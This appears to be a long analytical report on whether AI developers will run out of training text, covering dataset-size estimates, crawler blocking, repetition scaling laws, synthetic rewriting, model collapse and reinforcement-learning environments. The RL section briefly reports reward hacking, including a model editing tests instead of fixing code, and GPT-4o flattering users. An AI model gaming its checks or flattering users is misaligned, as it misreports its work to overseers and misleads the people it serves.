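Training compute can be used to estimate the size of datasets that developers keep secret. Epoch AI reports that compute for the leading language models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, and that the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into compute-optimal pretraining, the rule would give about 41 trillion tokens, very close to the largest disclosed total. Under the same rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so 5x as much compute each year requires about 2.2x as much data. Starting from 41 trillion tokens in July 2025, when xAI released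 Grok 4, demand would reach 400 trillion in the spring of 2028, so the original date still holds on these assumptions.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 tokens per active parameter. That is more than 30 times the rule's ratio of 20. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at DeepSeek's ratio would need about 240 trillion tokens, more than half of the effective stock.

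Neither figure is a good estimate for Grok 4. The ratio of 20 comes from dense models and may not suit other designs. Part of the compute also went into reinforcement learning, which does not use up web text in the same way. The two figures do show how little outsiders can infer. At the forecast's rate of growth, training sets would take two years to grow from 41 to 240 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's database entry for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, shows the same difficulty. It lists 150 trillion training tokens, which would be almost four times the largest total that any developer in the table has disclosed. OpenAI has not published the number, and Epoch AI probably worked it out from compute. The database gives 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run, and the model uses about 5 billion parameters on each token. Dividing the compute by six times the number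 of parameters gives about 160 trillion tokens. If the figure is right, OpenAI had already trained a fairly small model on a third to a half of the effective stock, counting repeats and synthetic text. The real figure could be far lower if the compute estimate includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

Estimates of dataset size disagree even for GPT-4, a famous older model. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from its training compute, while the database now gives 4.9 trillion.

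The lack of growth in disclosed totals therefore has several possible explanations. Developers with larger datasets may be keeping them secret. Those with fewer chips may have no use for more text. And since most of OpenAI's recent gains came from later stages of training, companies may have had better uses for their money than a larger crawl of the web. This last explanation would postpone the date when text runs out by slowing demand, but none of the three would mean that text had become plentiful.

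### Text that developers can't get or may not use

The forecast counts text that exists, but owners can withhold it. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked these files for sites in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. It found that within about a year, new restrictions had put roughly 5% of C4's text off limits to AI crawlers, including 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service forbade crawling for 45% of the collection.

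Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore, but Cloudflare can refuse the connection.

These restrictions would have a limited effect on the date of the crossing. Losing 28% of all usable text would bring it forward by about four and a half months, and losing 45% would bring it forward by eight months. Developers also keep the copies they already have, so a new block mainly denies them text that people write afterwards.

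A developer that respected every restriction on crawling could lose a small share of its text overall but a larger share of its best text, because many of the best-maintained sites block crawlers. The loss of quality could matter more than the loss of quantity, since much of the gain from better data has come from choosing good pages. Models would also know less about recent events.

A licence can restore access, but mostly to small amounts of text. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever written on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, or 0.2% of an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Such a deal may be worth the price for the quality of the discussions or a steady supply of new ones, but no plausible number of deals would change the forecast.

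Court rulings could matter more. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At 100,000 tokens a book, the books contain about 50 billion tokens, one six-thousandth of the effective stock. The ruling made books more expensive to obtain but did not reduce the amount of text on the web. A general rule that developers need permission to train on copyrighted text would have a far greater effect, because copyright covers most of what people publish online and no developer could negotiate with millions of owners.

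### Private messages and paid writers

A great deal of text is outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. These estimates are very rough. Scaling up from Facebook's share of internet traffic gives 3,000 trillion tokens for closed platforms, while using Reddit's share gives 140 trillion.

Adding all this text to a generous estimate of the indexed web would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, and developers would run out of text only a year and a half later than without it. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would gain even that much time. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Posts and messages are also likely to be worse training material than web pages, and because competing companies own them, no single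 developer could combine them all.

Developers could also pay people to write more. Suppose that 10 million people each type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year:

10 million × 40 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion words

That is about 88 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues put the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. At $30,000 per person, the total would be $300 billion, or about $3,400 per million tokens. If every word were good enough to keep, a year of this work would nearly double the stock of usable web text, which is roughly 100 trillion tokens before allowing for training on the same text more than once. That would delay the date when the text is used up by less than nine months.

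Real writers would produce far less, because hardly anyone can compose at typing speed all day. Paying for text makes sense only where a small amount is valuable, such as an expert's solution to a problem the web doesn't cover.

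## Whether a fixed amount of text can be stretched

The 2028 forecast already allows for some repetition of text. To postpone the date further, developers need to get more from each page than ordinary repetition provides. They can make memorising harder, change what the model has to predict, or have a model write new text based on the old.

### More passes over the same text

A model learns less from a second reading than from the first. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly the benefit fades by training more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. This gives a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

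D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how fast the value of repeating fades. The best fit was R* = 15.4.

Four passes over the text mean three repeats, so R/R* is 3/15.4, or 0.195. Since e^(−0.195) is 0.823, the repeats add 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or 2.7 times U, the amount of unique text. Four passes are therefore worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Forty passes mean 39 repeats, so R/R* is 2.53 and the repeats add only 14.2 times U.

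| Passes | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0x |
| 4 | 3.7x |
| 16 | 10.6x |
| 40 | 15.2x |
| No limit | 16.4x |

A direct test supports the figure for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

The rest of the table is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. In reality a model can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left most of those runs out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs and added a penalty to the predicted error. In its simplest form, with N for the number of parameters and P for a fitted constant,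 it is:

penalty = P × R × N/U

A model with ten times the parameters therefore loses ten times as much from each repeat. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two formulas by training the model that each predicted would be best for 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. The model chosen with the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes over the data. The model chosen with the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three passes, and it predicted new text better.

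The forecast's allowance for repetition probably still holds after the correction. The training run that would use up the stock has about 20 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, so its ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U) is 0.2. The two models in the experiment had ratios of 1.9 and 4.4. If the simple penalty still applies at the larger scale, repeating the data a few times should therefore do less harm there than in these tests.

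Repeating only part of a dataset can do more damage. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and the other 10% from a pool of repeated documents, whose size they varied. Repeating a large pool a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny pool thousands of times. Pools of intermediate size did the most harm. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst was about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times, which left the model no better than one trained without repeats on two thirds of the compute.

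The finding matters because developers repeat their best text on purpose and never catch every accidental copy. The most damaging number of repeats falls as models grow, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. If that trend continued, the number would reach three at 20 billion parameters, close to the two passes Reflection made over its code. However, Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using their formula to make exact predictions for very large models.

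### Making it harder to memorise

Regularisation means any change to training that discourages memorising. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A pattern that recurs across many documents keeps restoring the parameters that encode it, while the wording of a single page does not. Another kind, dropout, switches off a random part of the network at each step, so the model can't rely on any one memorised detail.

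Most developers use training settings from a time when text was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute should train a model. Their baseline used the usual settings, with the best model size and number of passes over the text that they could find. Models larger than this did worse. When they raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, larger models kept getting better. The best single model matched what the baseline would have achieved with 2.1 times as much text.

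Kim and colleagues then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, does better than its individual members because each one learns somewhat different patterns. Using five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as having 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that the gain would reach 5.17 times with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text.

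Running five models for every user would be expensive, but a developer can distil the ensemble into one small model. A student model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models of the same size.

The compute needed for training is harder to reduce. Each of the five models was 140 times larger than the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens, and under the paper's settings each would make about 16 passes over the data. Together they would take roughly 11,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass (140 × 16 × 5). A single compute-optimal pass over the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable web text would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The run that Villalobos and colleagues expect to use up the stock has only about 17 times that much compute. If compute keeps growing 5x a year, developers would have enough for the full method about four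 years after that run, though they could use weaker versions sooner.

The same paper reports a far larger gain, but much of it came from better settings. Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, and an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on all 73 billion, a gain of 17.5x. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised its average score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use the smaller batches.

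Other experiments confirm that weight decay matters. Lovelace and colleagues found that making it ten times stronger cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with strong weight decay and tested whether it also helped to train each model on every passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The improvement was larger for bigger models, but each training step required calculating the error a second time.

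### Learning by filling in gaps

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. In training, it receives a passage with a random share of the tokens hidden and predicts them from the text on both sides. It generates text by starting with a blank passage and filling it in over several steps. Because each training pass hides different tokens, the same passage gives the model new prediction problems.

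In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on small amounts of text. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached an error of 3.55 after 500 passes over the text, while the best ordinary model reached 3.71 after 50. Repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes with diffusion models, compared with four with ordinary models.

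Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, estimate the gain at more than threefold, because a diffusion model trained on 500 million different tokens did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each kind with about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model ended up scoring higher on coding tests.

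Diffusion models need far more compute to get there. In a single pass they can need up to 16 times as much as ordinary models for the same error, according to earlier work that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite. For the same compute, they also do best with two to five times as much text, as Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found. They become the better choice only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of compute at which a diffusion model catches up with an ordinary one:

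C ≈ 192 × U^2.17

For 500 million tokens, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, some 20,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass by an ordinary model. For 100 trillion tokens, it gives about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, a million times more than the largest known training run. The exact figure is unreliable because the formula comes from experiments with at most 100 million tokens, but the formula suggests that diffusion would help with small, specialised collections long before it helped with the whole web.

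Even the advantage of diffusion models on small collections may come from an unfair comparison. The ordinary models in these experiments had the usual weak regularisation, so they overfitted early. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison at 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower error, 3.60 against 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced its error to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. They judged the two about equal, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true error.

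*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by training models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six tests and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model trained on text with random gaps scored 48.0%, so the gaps explain almost all of the difference. An ordinary model trained with dropout scored highest, at 51.3%.

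Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried dropout on ordinary models and seen no benefit, but they had applied it only to the attention layers, which weight earlier tokens by their relevance to a prediction. Gao and colleagues found that dropout did little in those layers and helped most in the network's other main layers, so the two results may be compatible. Some researchers are now trying to get the benefit without the new kind of model. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes making the same random changes to the training text while keeping a model that writes from left to right.

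### Rewriting documents

A model can also turn existing text into more training data. Developers already do this on a large scale. K2-Horizon's training data, for example, includes 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The value this text adds depends on how it was made. A rewrite presents a known document in another form, whereas a newly generated document can combine ideas from several documents or contain things found in none of them.

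*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, May 2026) tests rewriting with a system called SynPro. A small model, the rewriter, rephrases each document or turns it into another format, such as a question with its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the rewriter for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the model being pretrained has not yet learned. When the model being pretrained stops improving, the system adjusts the rewriter and produces new rewrites.

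Yu and Xiong trained each model on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, which was 800 million tokens for a model with 400 million parameters. Plain repetition stopped helping after about 14 passes. With the rewrites, the model kept improving for more than four times as long, and they substituted for 5.2 times as much fresh text as repetition did. For their largest model, with 2 billion parameters, that ratio was 3.4. The gains ended after about three rounds of rewriting.

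The same paper reports a gain of 8.6x for the smallest model when it had 1.2 billion tokens, but such multiples can mislead. This model scored 51.2% after 48 billion tokens of fresh text and 51.3% after 61 billion. When more text makes so little difference, a tiny improvement in the score looks like a huge saving in data.

The scores may also overstate the benefit of the rewrites, because many of them have the same question-and-answer format as the tests. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 41.7% for one trained on fresh text, but it scored lower on choosing the right continuation of a passage, at 53.9% compared with 56.5%. The rewriter was an existing chat model trained on far more than a few billion tokens, so it may have added some outside knowledge despite being rewarded for faithfulness.

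*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) addressed that last problem. In part of the study, the rewriter was the same size as the model being trained and had learned only from the same 5 billion tokens. With the original text alone, a model with 3 billion parameters started to get worse after three passes. Adding rewrites gave a better result than the best run on the original text at every model size tested. The rewriter could not bring in outside knowledge, so this is the cleanest evidence that rewriting extracts more from a fixed amount of text.

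They also counted the cost of rewriting. If s is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites and M is the number of parameters in the rewriter, the total compute is:

C = 6ND + 4MsD

The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version. If it is as large as the model being trained and half of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds a third to the compute needed for training. A small rewriter adds very little.

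The other part of the study assumed plenty of text and a small, existing rewriter. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% for the smallest budgets to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. The fitted curve levels off at about 32% for general web text and at 77% for question answering. For mathematics and code, training only on rewrites worked best. Roberts and colleagues attribute the higher shares to the rewriter's training data, which covered those subjects better. In those subjects, then, much of the gain came from text that somebody else had already collected.

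But a model trained partly on rewritten text can outperform the model that rewrote it. One with 22 billion parameters, whose training data was 32% rewrites, predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

### New documents from links between old ones

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many are related. A research paper may describe a method and a program may carry it out. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use these links in three steps:

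1. Find pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training data.
2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give that model documents from the whole collection and have it write new ones to go with them.

Researchers started with 10 billion tokens of real text and trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. They either repeated the text 20 times or replaced some of the repeats with 75 billion synthetic tokens. Compared with repetition alone, adding synthetic text raised the average question-answering score by 2.3 points, while training on 200 billion different tokens of real text raised it by 5.5 points. The synthetic text therefore provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

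That is much less than an eightfold increase in data. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, 20 passes are worth about 12 times the original text, so the fresh text was worth only 1.7 times as much as the repeated text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the data, 42% of that gap is equivalent to about 25% more text. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula ignores overfitting.

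A larger test started with 50 billion tokens of real text and trained a model on a trillion tokens. In question answering, the synthetic text provided 48% of the gain that came from having roughly ten times as much real text. But in predicting ordinary web pages, it provided only a sixth of the gain, down from about half in the smaller test.

Synthetic documents also contain made-up facts. In the larger test, 8.7% of them had errors that a checking program could identify, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In the smaller test, 15.1% of the synthetic documents had such errors. For example, one real post complained that the staff at a San Diego café didn't know how to make good espresso, but the synthetic version called the café a stand-out and praised its staff.

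### Model collapse

If developers train each new model on the output of the last, such errors can build up and rare knowledge can disappear, a problem researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained this way first lose the unusual cases, in the tails of the distribution.

This can happen even if every model imitates its training data perfectly. Suppose that one page in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and a model writes a million pages. On average one of them will mention the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none will. A model trained only on those pages would have no information about the disease and could not reintroduce it. If each generation were trained only on a million pages written by the previous one, the chance that the disease had disappeared would be 53% after two generations and 73% after five.

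Real models do worse than this because they also favour typical text. Yu and Xiong compared their trained rewriter with the same model before training. When they grouped documents by subject, 99% of the trained model's rewrites stayed in the same group as the original, compared with 42% of the untrained model's. The untrained model's text was also more predictable than the originals. When it wrote questions and answers, 57% of the results had an answer that was wrong or unsupported by the source. The trained model was faithful to the source 96% of the time.

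Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse happens when model output replaces the real data, and that developers can avoid it by keeping the real data and adding to it. In the example, the original page about the disease would stay in every training set. Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons in that reply did not hold compute or the amount of data equal, so they do not show that adding synthetic text is the best use of either. But in their own experiment, Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch, which performed better than the one that generated the text.

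So collapse is a serious danger for a developer who discards human text or can no longer recognise it, but a much smaller one for a developer with a good archive of it. Human text is becoming harder to recognise as model-written pages spread. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 in their experiments with limited text, to keep out as much model-written text as they could.

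### How much time this buys

Each gain below is in addition to those from repetition, so it can be applied to the effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The last column assumes demand grows 2.4x a year.

| Method | Gain | Different tokens in the test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3x | 200 to 400 million | 4 months |
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1x | 200 million | 10 months |
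| Rewriting, largest model (Yu and Xiong) | 3.4x | 4 billion | 17 months |
| Strong weight decay, five models (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75x | 200 million | 18 months |

Together, these methods could reasonably be expected to multiply the effective stock by two to five, to between 600 and 1,500 trillion tokens. That would delay the date when the text runs out by ten months to almost two years, from 2028 to 2029 or 2030. If the gains from rewriting and from the ensemble multiplied in full, the stock would grow nearly 13x and the delay would be about three years. The gains probably overlap, though, because both methods make up for the falling value of repeated text. Even the lower end of the range could be too high if developers are short of compute when the text runs out.

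All of these figures come from experiments far smaller than a leading model's training run. Yang and colleagues' larger test had the highest deliberate limit on text, at 50 billion tokens, or about one two-thousandth of the usable web. It used roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 25,000 times less than the largest known training run. The evidence on whether the gains hold at larger scales is mixed. Kim and colleagues' gains held steady as they increased the text eightfold, but in Yu and Xiong's tests, rewriting helped a 2-billion-parameter model less than a 400-million-parameter one.

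## What reinforcement learning needs in place of text

The largest disclosed training datasets stopped growing in 2025, but models kept improving quickly. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training material. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names expert-made datasets as one large reason progress continued after developers had copied most of the web. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the whole difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to training after pretraining, because both started from the same pretrained model.

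A model can produce a lot of this material. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that by 2026 a model would write about 500,000 tokens in each attempt at a typical task, and assumed 64 attempts per task. That is 32 million tokens from a task that may take a few hundred words to describe. A million such tasks would yield 32 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire training set. But a model would learn much less from them than from the same amount of human text. If each attempt gives it at most one bit of feedback, 64 million attempts would give it at most 8 megabytes.

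Text is therefore plentiful at this stage of training, and the scarce inputs are tasks and reliable scoring.

### One task from start to finish

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a company's code or an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each environment comes with one or more tasks. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers and found that programming and mathematics tasks were the most common.

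One example of a programming task comes from a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when nobody had entered a username.

1. The developer sets up an isolated computer with Django's code as it stood just before a programmer fixed the bug. The model gets the bug report and can read files, edit them and run commands.
2. The model attempts a repair. It might find the login function, add two lines that stop it early when the username is missing, and run the program to check. It makes 64 separate attempts from the same starting point.
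3. Hidden tests score each attempt. Some of them failed before the real repair and should now pass. Others passed all along and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training procedure compares the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters.

For the last step, DeepSeek and many other developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each attempt a value:

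value = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

If 16 of the 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. The procedure then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these values. The values don't show which step fixed the bug, so the procedure also reinforces any useless steps in a successful attempt. The effect of those steps averages out only with training on many tasks.

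### Tasks that teach nothing

If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. The same happens if all 64 pass. The chance of getting at least one pass and one failure depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 3% | 86% |
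| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

This fits what buyers told Barber and Denain. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A task therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and developers have to keep finding harder ones. Some of the replacements are tasks that the model once could not solve and now sometimes can.

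Even a small set of tasks can take a lot of work to assemble. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training its Qwen model. Those questions had to be new to that phase of training, spread over many subjects, and as hard as possible without being beyond the model's ability. Finding such questions can take a great deal of computation. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, but Alibaba did not disclose how many examples it used.

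If the model never completes a task, a developer can fall back on a demonstration, which takes only one good trajectory from an expert.

### What is hard to supply

Researchers who build tests for AI agents usually write a few dozen to a few hundred tasks by hand. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that these are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

The settings can be cheap. SemiAnalysis put the price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million. A faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Another interviewee complained that many cheap copies were too buggy to be useful. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) also prioritizes the realism of environments over their number.

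Suppliers find it harder to maintain quality as they grow. They can usually find experts, but then have to check that those experts wrote sound tasks and did not ask a language model for them. One founder told Barber and Denain that this difficulty was the only thing limiting the company's revenue.

Buyers cared most about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Dylan Patel and AJ describe engineers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. The engineers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. In a task like the Django one, a model may find the real fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove. A scorer with such a loophole does more harm than one that gives no signal, because training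 makes the cheating more common.

Many office skills have no obvious score. If a developer wants better slide presentations, a supplier may hire consultants and designers to write a list of criteria, called a rubric. Another model then marks each presentation against it. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for medical answers. Rubrics greatly widen the range of skills a model can practise, but the result is only as good as the criteria and the model that applies them. Dylan Patel and AJ blame GPT-4o's habit of flattering its users partly on training that rewarded what users preferred.

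### Faults in carefully checked tasks

The Django bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that has the same structure as an RL environment. OpenAI created the test in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 existing tasks and removing the faulty ones. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

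| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", although the description never mentioned that name. Another task came from a single fix for three bugs. Its description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

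The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, and faulty tasks are hard for any model, so the audited tasks were more likely to be faulty than the rest. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the test's 500 tasks are faulty. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original repairs, which means their training data included those answers.

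OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later had to withdraw that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, but the best score had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

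Such faults would do similar damage in training. If a hidden test requires a particular function name, all 64 attempts will usually fail and the developer will have wasted the compute. If one attempt guesses the name, GRPO gives it a value of +7.9, which strongly reinforces guessing. Tasks that engineers write for training may have fewer faults, since both of these benchmarks reused bug reports that people had written for each other. But three expert reviews per task were not enough to make SWE-bench Verified sound.

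### Whether practice carries over

The number of tasks developers need depends mostly on transfer, which is how well a model generalises from one kind of practice task to another.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict that reinforcement learning will produce skills that transfer well to new tasks once models are trained on thousands of varied environments. Before GPT-3, developers tuned a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could handle many tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, and concede that the skills it now produces weaken quickly outside the tasks used in training.

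They also estimate how much practice that would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. A run with a thousand times as much compute, similar to the largest pretraining runs of the time, would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, or 53 million hours. If each task would take a person eight hours, that comes to 6.6 million tasks, which would cost $6.6 billion at $1,000 each.

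To avoid writing so many tasks by hand, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training". The model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves identically, so the original provides the correct answers. They admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need exact copies. They also doubt that this method alone would automate all work.

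All three founded Mechanize, which sells environments. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists among its investors both Sholto Douglas, a leading supporter of current methods, and Dwarkesh Patel, one of their best-known critics. According to The Decoder, Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any computer-based job, and the other two founders thought 20 to 30.

The comparison with GPT-3 also leaves out a difference in supply. Varied text was already on the web at almost no cost, and one scoring rule, predicting the next token, worked for all of it. In reinforcement learning, each new kind of task may need its own scorer.

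### Experiments on transfer

In 2025 Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested transfer with 92,000 problems in six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. They compared practice in a single area with practice in a mixture. Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised something else, but they made substantial gains in logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when they practised those directly. Pretraining data contains plenty of material on the first three areas and much less on the others.

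The training method also affects how well gains in one subject carry over to others. Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 open models in 2025 and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics had not improved correspondingly elsewhere. They then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. When they used reinforcement learning, the gains carried over well to other subjects, but when they trained it to imitate worked solutions, it often lost some of its general ability. Imitation may therefore explain some of the poor transfer in the open models.

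Office tasks are closer to what Mechanize has in mind. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, trained agents in a detailed simulation of a company and found that the gains carried over to tasks outside it. This is encouraging for teaching office work with a limited number of environments, but the paper comes from Surge AI, another company that sells environments. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, transfer less well to other abilities.

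A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only brings out ones the model already has. The Tsinghua study by Yue, Chen and colleagues, which Dwarkesh Patel raised with Douglas, supports the second view. Given many attempts, often more than a hundred, the original models overtook the trained ones in the number of problems solved.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training might raise the 2% to 70%, which would make the model far more useful even though it could already find the solution before training.

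Later in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia found evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems in five areas for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. It improved most on the kinds of problems the original had been worst at.

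These results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts, especially on complex tasks that are rare in pretraining data. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to make a skill reliable when pretraining has already taught it, and practice on other tasks can help. It can still build a skill that pretraining has taught little of, but the model probably has to practise that skill directly.

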